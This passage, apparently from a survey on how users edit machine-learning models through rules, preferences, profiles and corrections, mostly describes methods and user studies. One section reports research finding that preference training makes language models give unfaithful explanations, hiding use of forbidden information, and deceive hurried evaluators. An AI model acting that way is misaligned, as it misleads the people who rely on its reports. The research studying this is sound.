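Suppose agreement is 0.60 and $F_1$ is 0.90, for a score of 0.75. A batch that changes them to 0.70 and 0.88 raises the score to 0.79, so FROTE keeps it. A next batch that changes them to 0.72 and 0.85 would lower the score to 0.785, so FROTE drops it. In their tests, Alkan and colleagues stopped after 200 rounds or when the new records equaled half the original dataset. For a lender with 10,000 past loans, half would be 5,000 new records, or about 25 per round over 200 rounds.

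FROTE weights the two parts of the score equally because the ideal weights would match how often each kind of case will occur, which isn't known in advance. If the rule covers only 5% of applicants, each of them counts about 19 times as much as any other applicant. A batch can then raise the score while increasing the total number of mistakes.

Because of this score, FROTE also handles some edits badly. Suppose the officer had raised the threshold from 50,000 to 60,000. The new rule approves people above 60,000, whom the model mostly approves already. The rule doesn't cover an applicant who earns 55,000, so FROTE compares the model's answer for her with the old label, which is probably "approved". To tighten the policy, the officer would have to add a separate rule that refuses people below 60,000. The overlay doesn't need that rule because it refuses anyone who meets only the old conditions.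 That is a guess about what the officer meant, since an applicant may deserve a loan for some other reason.

Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight public datasets, using feedback rules made by randomly altering rules learned from a model, such as by changing "at least" to "at most". Generating new records improved the results more than relabelling alone did, especially when the training data contained few or no cases that the rule covered. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary between answers, needed the most new data, and its performance on cases the rules didn't cover fell the most. On a dataset of wine ratings, its agreement with the rules rose by 35 percentage points, while $F_1$ on those other cases fell by 0.023. With two more flexible types of model, average $F_1$ on such cases changed by no more than 0.001 on any dataset, though individual decisions may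 still have changed.

### From a tree to a network and back

FROTE changes a model only through its training data. Chen and colleagues' CoExplain writes the user's rules into the network's parameters. Its explanation is a *decision tree*, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests in which each path from the top to an answer is an if-then rule.

CoExplain first fits a surrogate tree to a trained neural network, a step called *distillation*. Chen and colleagues adjust the tree's depth to make it as faithful to the network as they can.

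Suppose the lender's tree has two tests. If the applicant earns less than 50,000, the answer is "refuse". Otherwise, the answer is "approve" if she has at least 10,000 in savings and "refuse" if she doesn't. The officer changes the income threshold to 40,000, and CoExplain converts the edited tree into a new network.

Each test becomes a pair of neurons. For income $x$ and threshold $\tau$, both in thousands, they are

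$$a_{\text{yes}}=s(x-\tau),\qquad a_{\text{no}}=s(-x+\tau)$$

The function $s$ returns 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. The two neurons have opposite weights, +1 and −1, and opposite biases, $-\tau$ and $+\tau$, so one returns 1 whenever the other returns 0. With an income of 45 and a threshold of 40, their inputs are 5 and −5, so "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0.

A path through several tests needs an "and", which the next layer computes as

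$$p\wedge q=\max(0,\;p+q-1)$$

The result is 1 if $p$ and $q$ are both 1, and 0 if either is 0. The last layer adds the paths that lead to the same answer and caps the total at 1, which works as an "or". For an applicant with an income of 45,000 and savings of 15,000, the path to "approve" gives $\max(0,1+1-1)=1$ and both paths to "refuse" give 0.

With switches, the network matches the tree exactly. But training requires functions that change gradually, so CoExplain replaces each switch with the logistic function, and the match becomes approximate near the thresholds. For example, an applicant with an income of 40,500 and savings of 10,500 just passes both tests. Each "yes" neuron gives 0.62 and each "no" neuron 0.38. The path to "approve" gives $0.62+0.62-1=0.24$, while the paths to "refuse" add up to 0.38, so the network would refuse an applicant whom the tree approves. The number of applicants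 affected depends on how the developers scale the inputs.

At this point the system has the officer's rules but may not be very accurate, so Chen and colleagues offer two kinds of further training. They based these on a study in which 14 people, most of them students outside computer science, wrote rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Most participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones supplied as a guide. They had trouble choosing thresholds, such as what blood pressure counts as high, and wanted help that left the structure of their rules alone. Some also wanted suggestions for changing the structure, as long as they kept the core of their work.

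*Threshold enhancement* changes only the biases in the first layer, where the thresholds are. Training might move the income threshold from 40,000 to 41,500, but it can't add a test. If the lender's policy requires exactly 40,000, the officer can lock the threshold, and CoExplain then freezes the biases of the threshold's two neurons.

*Topology enhancement* lets training change every parameter. CoExplain also adds spare neurons whose weights start at zero, so training can build new tests. It then distils the retrained network into a new tree and shows it next to the officer's. She can accept all or part of the new tree.

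To keep the new tree from drifting too far from hers, training minimizes a loss with three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{data}}(\hat y,y)+\lambda_b\,L_{\text{behaviour}}(\tilde y,\tilde y')+\lambda_t\,L_{\text{topology}}(\hat d,d)$$

$L_{\text{data}}$ compares the network's predictions $\hat y$ with the correct answers $y$. $L_{\text{behaviour}}$ compares the answers of the newly distilled tree, $\tilde y$, with those of the officer's tree, $\tilde y'$. $L_{\text{topology}}$ compares the shapes of the two trees. The officer sets $\lambda_b$ with a slider for how similar the answers should be, and $\lambda_t$ with a slider for how similar the structure should be.

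The difference in shape is the *tree edit distance* $d$, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and updates that turn one tree into the other. Replacing the savings test with a debt test is one update. Adding a job tenure test just before "approve" takes two insertions, one for the test and one for the new "refuse" that follows if the applicant fails it. Making both changes gives a tree with a distance of 3 from the original.

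Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can't reduce this distance directly, because the distance is a count made on a tree outside the network. Chen and colleagues therefore train a stand-in, $\hat d$, that estimates the distance from the network's parameters. As printed, the third term penalizes errors in the estimated distance, not a large distance, although its stated purpose is to keep the new tree close to the user's. The officer can also protect particular rules during training. Freezing them can reduce accuracy too much, so CoExplain instead gives changes to those rules more weight in the distance.

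### What each route guarantees

The officer needs to know whether the system will always apply her threshold, what else will change, and how to take the edit back.

| Route | Does the system always obey the rule? | What else can change? | How to undo the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft overlay | No | Only cases that meet the old or new conditions | Delete the rule |
| Hard overlay | Yes with one rule, not always with several | Only cases that meet the old or new conditions | Delete the rule |
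| FROTE | No | Any case | Restore the old model or retrain without the rule |
| CoExplain before further training | Yes, except close to a threshold | Any case where the tree and the original network disagree | Restore the old network |
| CoExplain after further training | Only as far as the locks and sliders allow | Any case | Restore the old tree or network |

With CoExplain, it is easy to overlook changes outside the edited rule. Suppose the officer edits one threshold in a distilled tree that agrees with the original network on 90% of applicants. The converted network follows the tree for everyone, so answers can also change for the other 10%, even those who earn far more than 50,000. Further training on the lender's data may recover some of the lost accuracy, but not necessarily the original answers. The overlay and FROTE start from the original model or its data, so they keep information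 that the rules leave out.

Alkan and colleagues compared FROTE with both versions of the overlay, using three randomly altered rules at a time and averaging over 50 runs. The table gives their results for logistic regression on two datasets, as changes from the original model.

| Method | Agreement with rules, breast cancer | $F_1$ elsewhere, breast cancer | Agreement with rules, mushrooms | $F_1$ elsewhere, mushrooms |
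|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft overlay | +0.008 | −0.012 | +0.046 | −0.001 |
| Hard overlay | +0.021 | −0.313 | +0.202 | −0.168 |
| FROTE | +0.080 | −0.014 | +0.049 | 0.000 |

The hard overlay's large losses elsewhere almost certainly come from cases that meet only the old conditions. The overlay gives all of these cases the opposite answer, and they are the only cases outside the new rules that it can change. Changing "at least" to "at most" creates a great many such cases, while moving an income threshold by 10,000 creates far fewer. The comparison therefore puts the overlay at a disadvantage, since Daly and colleagues recommend it for small adjustments such as a new age limit. A lender could use an overlay on the day the policy changes and retrain the model later, as both groups of researchers suggest.

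Removing an overlay rule undoes its effect exactly, because the model never changed. FROTE spreads a rule's effect through the model's parameters, so it can't be subtracted. But if the lender keeps the original data, the rules and the generated records, it can trace who requested each rule and retrain without the one it wants to remove. CoExplain keeps a history of the changes that training makes to the tree. A preview can also help users catch a bad edit. Lee and Teo's RuleEdit shows users the projected effect of a new threshold before they commit to it.

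### Rules that conflict, overlap or cover few cases

A second loan officer might add the rule "if the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse". The two rules then conflict for an applicant who has a master's degree, earns 45,000 and missed a payment last year. Alkan and colleagues describe three ways to settle the conflict before training. The lender can exclude these applicants from both rules and leave them to the model. It can write a new rule for them that mixes the two answers, such as a 50% chance of approval. FROTE applies that rule by labelling about half the generated records "approved". Or the lender can ask the two officers to agree.

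Conflicts become more likely as rules accumulate. For some of their datasets, Alkan and colleagues couldn't find a set of 15 or 20 rules without a conflict. But they had altered those rules at random, and coworkers writing rules for the same policy probably contradict each other less often. A decision tree avoids conflicts because each applicant follows only one path, but the person who writes it has to decide which test comes first.

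Even rules that agree can interfere with each other in the overlay. Suppose one edit raises the income threshold for approval from 50,000 to 60,000, and another rule approves anyone who has been a customer for ten years. A ten-year customer who earns 55,000 meets the old income threshold but not the new one, so the overlay treats the edit as a reason to refuse her. If it checks the income rule first, the hard version can refuse her even though the other rule approves her. This may explain why the hard overlay agreed with the breast cancer rules less than FROTE did, which would be impossible if it followed every rule.

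A rule that covers few past cases causes a different problem, because FROTE needs at least six records that meet the rule, one to start from and five neighbours. Suppose the officer's rule also requires that the applicant moved to the country within the past year, and the lender has only two such records. FROTE temporarily drops the condition whose removal brings in the most records, and repeats this until it has enough. It then bases new records on these, but makes each new one meet the full rule. The new records all describe recent arrivals, but their other details may come from people who have lived in the country for decades.

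FROTE's gains were largest for rules like this, which covered no cases in the training data. But the tests counted an answer as correct if it matched the rule, so they measured how well the model followed the rule, whether or not the rule was right. Alkan and colleagues also ran a test in which the expert was wrong and the old labels still applied. Each generated record got the expert's answer with probability $p$ and otherwise usually kept the answer of the record it was based on. On the mushroom data, agreement with the true labels rose by 25 percentage points with $p = 0.8$ and by 17 with full confidence in the rule ($p = 1$). On the wine data, it rose by 45 points with $p = 0.6$ and by 34 with full confidence. The results varied a lot between runs, and $p$ made hardly any difference on the breast cancer data. Still, it can help if experts state their doubts about a rule.

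### How developers and experts edit rules

These tests of the overlay and FROTE used simulated users, so they can't show what people do with an editable rule. *AIMEE* (AI Model Explorer and Editor) lets developers edit rules for a model. It relabels data and generates records as FROTE does, retrains the model, and shows how the new model differs from the old one (*AIMEE*, 2022). *AIMEE* (2023) reports that 23 participants across two studies interpreted the rules correctly. They also described where rules helped, where they didn't, and how teams could use them to work together.

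Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*, studied engineers who write rules for extracting information from text. In their tool, RulesLearner, the rules are the model, so editing a rule changes the model directly. A program learns candidate rules from labelled sentences, and an expert keeps, edits or rejects them. A sentence counts as a match if it meets any of the rules the expert has kept.

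The task was to find sentences about communication between the parties in business contracts. The training sentences came from 149 IBM procurement contracts and the test sentences from 11 contracts of other companies, so rules that fit only IBM's wording would fail. Four engineers worked with the learned rules for about half an hour. For comparison, an engineer with similar experience and another with more than ten years wrote rules from scratch with the same interface.

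The four engineers' results varied widely. The best reached an $F_1$ score of 0.55, close to the 0.56 of the most experienced engineer, and another scored 0.39. Three of the four did better than the similar engineer without learned rules, who scored 0.22. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on the same sentences, which scored between 0.36 and 0.44 depending on its size. The four engineers averaged about 0.35 individually, no better than the network. When Yang and colleagues pooled the rules of three engineers at a time, three of the four combinations scored 0.55 and the other scored 0.42. With so few people, one strong engineer can account for much of these results.

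The lowest score, 0.11, came from an engineer whose rules had scored 0.78 on the training sentences. RulesLearner displayed the training score throughout, and Yang and colleagues suspect that she built her rules to raise it. She said that she hadn't worked with this category of sentence before. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their rule-writing sessions, where one participant said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic. A score computed on separate contracts would have shown the engineer that her rules didn't work well on new text.

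A rule may look excellent on its own but add nothing because the rules already chosen match the same sentences. RulesLearner therefore lets the expert see how adding a rule would change the whole collection's score. When she drops a condition from a rule, it shows the additional sentences that the broader rule matches, correctly or incorrectly. A loan officer could use the same kind of display to review the applicants between 40,000 and 50,000 before changing the threshold for all of them.

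## How do stated preferences and written corrections feed back into a model?

Writing a rule means choosing conditions and thresholds, which is hard even for engineers. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer, list their interests, or point out a mistake in ordinary words. Developers usually train the model on the preferences, store the interests outside it, and add the written corrections to the prompt, the text given to a language model before it answers.

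### Choosing the better of two answers

Suppose a mail filter built on a language model gives the buyer two explanations for junking the brake-pad message. Explanation A cites the words "offer" and "today", and explanation B cites the supplier's new address. She picks the one she prefers. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score. In the usual model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

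$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.8 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that she prefers A is 0.69. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.8 and 11.0 would give the same probability.

If she picks B, training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise B's score and lower A's. The push on each score is proportional to 0.69, the probability the reward model had given to A. If she had picked A, the push would have been proportional to 0.31, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more than an expected one.

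Developers can then use the reward model for *best-of-N* sampling, in which the language model writes several responses and the system shows the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. Developers can also train the language model itself on the preferences. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The buyer's choice then has a small influence on the parameters the model uses for every response.

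When a user picks response B over response A, her choice doesn't show why. B may have been true, shorter, or less like an accusation. The reward model has to infer her reasons from many comparisons, and what it has learned is hard to interpret. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that trains another model to describe why one response scores higher than another. The method tests these descriptions experimentally and uses the results to improve them.

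### When the more persuasive explanation wins

The buyer also can't tell which explanation is faithful. If the filter reacted to the new address, B is faithful, but A may sound more sensible. A reward model has the same problem because it too receives only the text. Training on preferences may therefore favour explanations that people like over ones that match what the model did.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model solved algebra problems with the solution in the prompt and an instruction not to use it. In the other, it chose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned someone's occupation, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. The researchers then reran the model without the solution or the occupation. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct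 or stereotyped answer only when the forbidden information was there, and the explanation didn't mention using it.

The problem already appeared with best-of-N sampling: choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised algebra accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The researchers also trained the model with DPO, using two existing reward models to rank its responses. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations when the model gave one answer per question.

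| Training | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Larger reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Larger reward model, with a disclaimer if the answer changed | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Larger reward model, with a disclaimer only if the forbidden information had led to the correct or stereotyped answer | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The researchers also took the majority answer from 16 attempts. Across both ways of answering, ordinary DPO made unfaithful explanations more common in six of eight comparisons. The two exceptions both involved pronouns and the smaller reward model.

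The researchers' remedy was to add the disclaimers in the last two rows. Before scoring a response, they checked whether the model's answer changed without the forbidden information. If it did, they added a disclaimer that the model had used the information, so that the reward model could penalize the response. Across both reward models, this produced fewer unfaithful explanations than ordinary DPO in 14 of 16 comparisons. However, developers must know in advance what information to remove, which will be difficult outside a controlled test.

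An explanation that mentions the solution also reveals that the model disobeyed its instructions, so the reward models may have been penalizing the disobedience. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a similar preference. They used GPT-4o as a reward model to score pairs of responses that gave the same answer, one with a faithful explanation and one without. It preferred the unfaithful response 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the pair. The preference remained strong for two kinds of misleading cue that came with no instruction to ignore them.

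In both sets of tests, the judge was an AI model. For evidence from human judges, Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training a model on preferences led it to produce explanations that deceived evaluators who were short of time.

Optimizing explanations doesn't always make them less faithful. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) describes a recommender whose explanations are optimized to help predict what a customer will do next. These explanations scored about as well as alternatives on faithfulness, or better. The danger probably comes from rewarding explanations for how they read, and it looks safer to reward them for predicting something that developers can check.

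### Editing a profile in words

Most recommenders represent each user as a long list of numbers, which the user can't read or correct. An editable profile describes the user's interests in words instead. *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024) explains that editing such a profile changes the recommender's input but not the learned model. The edit therefore affects only that user and is easy to undo.

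*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents LACE, a recommender that adapts the concept bottleneck model to documents such as research papers. LACE turns each sentence in a reader's saved papers, and each concept in a large collection, into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). The concepts whose vectors are closest to those of the reader's sentences become the reader's profile.

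LACE then divides the sentences among the concepts, using a method that finds the closest overall match. Each concept $i$ gets a value, which is a weighted average of its sentences:

$$V_i=\frac{\sum_j Q_{ji}\,s_j}{\sum_j Q_{ji}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the vector for sentence $j$ and $Q_{ji}$ is the weight linking it to concept $i$. If the concept "sentiment analysis" has a weight of 0.3 for a sentence at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.1 for a sentence at (0.5, 0.5), its value is their weighted average, (0.8, 0.2), which is closer to the first sentence. LACE ranks a new paper by how close its sentences are to the best-matching concept values in the profile.

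If the reader switches off "sentiment analysis", LACE ignores that value. If she renames the concept, LACE divides up the sentences again and recomputes the values. Neither edit requires retraining.

The averages make each concept personal, so "sentiment analysis" has a different value for someone who reads about film reviews than for someone who reads about elections. In one test without any training on readers' choices, LACE's ranking score fell from 27.5 to 3.9 out of 100 when it used the concepts' own vectors instead of the averages. But the averages make new interests hard to add. If a reader of sentiment analysis papers adds "protein folding", its value has to come from sentences about sentiment analysis. Mysore and colleagues consider adding a completely new interest to be closer to search than to recommendation.

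In a study of 20 computer science researchers, participants improved their recommendations by 20–47% by interacting with the profile. They saved the papers they wanted to read and then adjusted their recommendations. Each person also used a comparison system that only let them choose which past papers counted. Recommendations scored higher when the saved papers appeared closer to the top of the list.

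| Measure | LACE, before → after | Gain | Comparison system, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of first saved paper | 70.8 → 90.0 | 27% | 67.0 → 85.4 | 27% |
| Ranking of top 5 | 50.9 → 74.8 | 47% | 48.3 → 67.5 | 40% |
| Ranking of top 20 | 71.7 → 86.2 | 20% | 69.2 → 82.0 | 19% |

The reported gain is correct, but people gained almost as much by choosing among past papers, and the difference in gains was not statistically significant. The "before" scores were taken after participants had corrected their profiles, on average by deleting about five wrong or redundant concepts and adding about one. The later gain came mostly from choosing which concepts to include or exclude, which they did about seven times each. The study shows that people can steer recommendations with a readable profile, but it doesn't measure how much correcting the profile helps.

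Developers can also add a profile to a recommender they already have. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) reports doing this with seven recommenders for clothing, film trailers and music. Adding interests, removing them and stating dislikes all moved the recommendations in the intended direction, and the recommenders kept most of their accuracy.

### What happens to an edit on Instagram?

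Editable profiles now reach a very large audience. Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025, according to *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated). By June 2026 the feature also covered the main feed and the Explore page, and was available worldwide in English. Users see an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and can type in topics they want more or less of. A post recommended because of one of these topics may carry a label such as "From Running", so users can sometimes see how a topic has affected their recommendations.

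Meta's *User Control* lists this feature alongside older ones that work differently. For example, hiding a post on Facebook trains the company's systems to show fewer posts like it. Editing a topic has a more direct effect. *CLEAR*, a paper from Meta (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), describes how the system stores the user's additions and removals separately from the interests it infers. These edits override its inferences until the user changes the edits.

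When a user adds "painting", the system searches for painting videos and temporarily ranks them higher. It can also reserve a few of the top positions for them. A counter tracks how many she has seen recently, so that they don't take over her feed. None of this changes the model's parameters directly, but her likes and skips enter the recommender's ordinary training data, so the edit can affect the parameters later.

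In Meta's own tests, 393 users said that about 88.5% of the interests they were shown were accurate. When they rejected one, the most common reason (41%) was that they had watched such videos without being interested in the topic. Another 29% of rejections were for passing interests. Both are hard to detect from viewing history alone, so they are good cases for letting users correct a profile.

Among people who went on to watch more than ten videos, an average of 79.6% of a user's newly added interests led to at least one matching video the same day. In a randomized experiment, removing all the special treatment for new interests lowered the rate by 33.5 percentage points, which implies that roughly 46% of new interests would have had a match without it. This figure is approximate because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of a match. Of the 33.5 points, 13.7 came from searching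 for more videos, 11.1 from the reserved positions and 8.7 from the higher ranking, though the split depends on the order in which the researchers removed these three treatments.

Adding an interest therefore changes the feed, but users' reactions were mixed. They liked 11.55% of the videos that matched a stated interest and 9.90% of other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them.

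The effect of removing a topic is harder to judge. Meta already filtered out topics that users had removed, and adding a method that demoted similar content made removed topics reappear 11.8% less often on the same day. This relative figure doesn't show how often people still saw a topic they had removed.

### An outside test on TikTok

No independent test of Instagram's topic editor seems to have appeared yet. The closest evidence is from TikTok. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the app's "Not interested" button. Software ran the accounts, and the researchers copied one account's viewing history to several others so that the accounts differed only in the actions taken afterwards.

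In the first test, accounts with a history of watching cooking videos each went through 200 more videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it and 16% for accounts that skipped it. For accounts that pressed "Not interested", it made up 4.75%, which was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no history of watching cooking.

The researchers then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. After a period of rejecting a topic, some accounts started watching it again while others kept rejecting it. In 11 of the 15 tests, accounts that had only skipped the videos got significantly more of the topic if they resumed watching than if they kept rejecting it. The same was true in five tests for accounts that had used the button.

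This is a somewhat reasonable way for a recommender to respond, since watching a video is evidence of interest. But someone who rejected betting videos to break a habit would probably want that choice to stay in effect even if they later watched one. Meta's design, in which a stated preference overrides later inferences, should suit that person better if it works as described.

The TikTok accounts were also more consistent than most people, because they focused on one topic and pressed the button every time the software recognized it. TikTok may have changed its system since the tests. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date.

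### Correcting a language model in writing

A written correction can give a model more information than a topic can, for example by correcting a fact the model has wrong. In TeachMe, a question-answering system, such corrections change later answers without changing the model. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. The system answers that it can, because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. The system's second attempt relies on the claim that magnets attract copper. The user marks that claim as false, and the system then answers correctly.

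TeachMe stores both corrections as sentences in a memory. When someone later asks about a copper pan, it searches the memory for sentences that share words with the question and adds up to five of them to the prompt, which is how a correction affects the model's answer.

For each possible answer, the model writes a short argument whose statements together imply that answer. The model then judges whether each statement is true, and the system discards the argument if any statement fails. The system also has the model try arguments that begin with each retrieved sentence. It chooses the answer with the highest-scoring argument, so the answer depends on the reasoning that the user sees and corrects.

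Eight people from the researchers' organization each corrected TeachMe on five science questions, which took them 19 minutes on average. Afterwards it answered 97% of those questions correctly. On 26 new, closely related questions about the same five scientific facts, its accuracy rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that were difficult for TeachMe. In a broader test, a simulated user supplied the key fact for every training question the system got wrong, and accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%.

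In that broader test, the main obstacle was retrieving the right correction. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 questions that the system still got wrong. For 27 of them, the needed fact was in the memory but the search didn't retrieve it. For another 12, nobody had supplied it.

A correction can also make an answer worse if TeachMe retrieves it for an unrelated question. One user had taught TeachMe that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. It retrieved that sentence for a question about which animal breathes with gills, and changed its answer from salmon to penguins. In the broader test, about a quarter of the improvements that the researchers examined came from irrelevant facts that happened to push TeachMe towards the right answer.

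Later researchers have tried to limit when a memory applies. In *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search*, Mysore, Dhanania and colleagues (2025) built a search system with a memory that users can edit. Another part of the system estimates whether a query needs personalizing, so that users only have to adjust the memory when it matters.

### Does the answer follow the written reasoning?

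Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user can correct a step and ask the model to continue. The corrected text becomes part of the prompt, but the model, unlike TeachMe, doesn't have to base its answer on it. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the reasoning by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, a method that Ferreira and colleagues trace to Lanham and colleagues (2023). If the answer stays the same when a necessary step is wrong, correcting that step probably won't change it either.

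The algebra test shows how weak the connection between a model's explanation and its answer can be. Even before any training on preferences, removing the solution from the prompt lowered the model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points but changed the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution by only 1.6 points. In many cases, the model seems to have relied on the solution but presented the algebra as its own work. As with an edited surrogate, correcting a line of that algebra could improve the explanation without changing the answer.

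## Do people's concept corrections lead to better decisions?

Most of the reported gains from concept corrections come from tests with simulated users. Cagliyan et al. and Shi et al. both call these simulated corrections "human intervention". Koh et al. acknowledge the need for more careful studies with people.

When a person corrects a model's concepts, the correction can affect the accuracy of the concepts, the model's answer and the person's own decision. Suppose a mail filter misses the time pressure in a fake invoice and classifies the message as legitimate. A bookkeeper corrects the time pressure concept, but the filter's answer may not change, and she may refuse to pay the invoice regardless of that answer. A simulated test corrects the concepts automatically and measures the accuracy of the model's answer, but not of a person's decision.

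### What a simulated user knows

*NeRD* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses skin conditions from images. Its "Clinician Intervention" experiment simulated corrections by replacing wrong concepts with the dataset's stored labels in 73 cases. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. But the program corrected only cases with a wrong diagnosis, so a correction could never make a right diagnosis wrong. A real clinician doesn't know in advance which diagnoses are wrong.

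*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar test on cancer images, in which a program replaced every wrong concept. Scores improved by between 0.011 (for masses) and 0.139 (for lung nodules), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test assumes someone already knows which concepts are wrong, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Real people don't always know the right value for a concept. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to describe two bird photos each. For each of 28 features, such as wing colour, participants gave a probability to every option they found plausible. About half the photos were ones the researchers' models usually got wrong. When the researchers entered these descriptions into a model, some corrected a wrong answer and others made a right answer wrong. Participants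 tended to overestimate the probability of likely options and underestimate that of unlikely ones. They never saw the model's own concept values, so the experiment didn't test how well people spot a model's mistakes.

### Sorting emails and sparrows

The best evidence on people's decisions comes from two experiments by Bogani, Debole and colleagues in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* After exclusions, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate in one experiment, and another 342 classified birds in photos as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows in the other.

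Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. One group worked without the model, and another saw only its answer. A third group also saw six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails or "striped chest" for birds, and whether the model had detected each one. The fourth group could also click a concept to switch it on or off, and the model then recomputed its answer. Nobody found out during the task whether their decisions were right.

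| Support | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. With birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the model's answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that concepts help more than the answer alone. Someone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored 80%, only three points below the group with editable concepts.

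Participants had to catch the model's errors to beat that score. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.047). There was no such benefit for birds. The overall figures imply that people with fixed concepts got only about half of the misclassified birds right, compared with roughly 69% for people without the model. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), but it suggests that a wrong answer with reasons can mislead people who would have done better alone.

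### How well did people edit?

Participants mostly edited in the right places. They changed 22% of the wrong concept values and 9% of the right ones for emails, and 33% and 5% for birds. A simulated user would have changed all of the wrong values and none of the right ones.

Part of the shortfall arose because 31 of the 87 participants who could edit concepts in the email experiment, and 30 of the 86 in the bird experiment, never edited anything. Those who did edit still changed only about a third of the wrong values in the email experiment and half in the bird experiment.

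Editing concepts was associated with better decisions about birds but not about emails. Participants were right about 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues suggest that people needed less help with emails and that the email concepts were more subjective.

The email model may also have left editors little to fix. In the researchers' tests, it classified 92.3% of emails correctly with the concepts it had detected and about 93% with the true concepts, so perfect corrections would have removed very few of its errors. The bird model's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 100% with the true concepts, though this increase is somewhat artificial because the dataset labels concepts by species. Still, the researchers chose photos that clearly showed all six features, so a careful editor had a good chance of getting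 the right answer from the model.

### Did editing help, or did better participants edit?

When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited, accuracy in the bird group that could edit concepts rose from 83% to 86%. That was significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer, though barely (p = 0.049), but not significantly better than the 82% for people who saw fixed concepts (p = 0.710). The editors were right on 65% of the birds the model got wrong, compared with 60% for the whole group.

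This comparison has a serious weakness because people chose for themselves whether to edit, although the researchers assigned them to groups at random. The editors may have been more careful to begin with, and careful people would probably have scored higher with fixed boxes too.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because leaving out non-editors didn't produce a comparable improvement in the email experiment. Their detailed results weaken this argument. Compared with people who had no support, the editable email group had 1.65 times the odds of a right answer, and leaving out non-editors raised this to 2.04. In the bird experiment, leaving them out raised it from 1.98 to 2.69. Editors therefore did better in both experiments, even though editing a particular email wasn't associated with a better decision about it,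 which is the pattern self-selection would produce.

Comparing answers from the same people is more persuasive. Among those who edited at least once, the odds of a right answer were almost three times as high on birds for which they changed a concept as on other birds. Some people being more careful than others can't easily explain this. However, people may have edited mainly when the bird's features were easy to see, and those birds may have been easier to classify even without the edits.

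The bird experiment also lost participants unevenly. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group without support and nine were in the group with editable concepts. After the first 400 participants, the researchers stopped assigning people at random and filled the smaller groups. The results were the same when they analysed only those first 400. But removing inattentive people from the group without support may have raised its score, in which case the model helped more than the experiment shows.

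Editing may also help people accept right answers. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the model classified correctly, people who could not edit the concepts seemed less likely to accept the answer when more of the displayed concepts were wrong, a tendency not seen in people who could edit them. The difference between the groups was small but statistically significant (p = 0.042). This may be because people who can edit a concept can correct it and see that the answer stays the same.

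### Dermatologists and blackjack players

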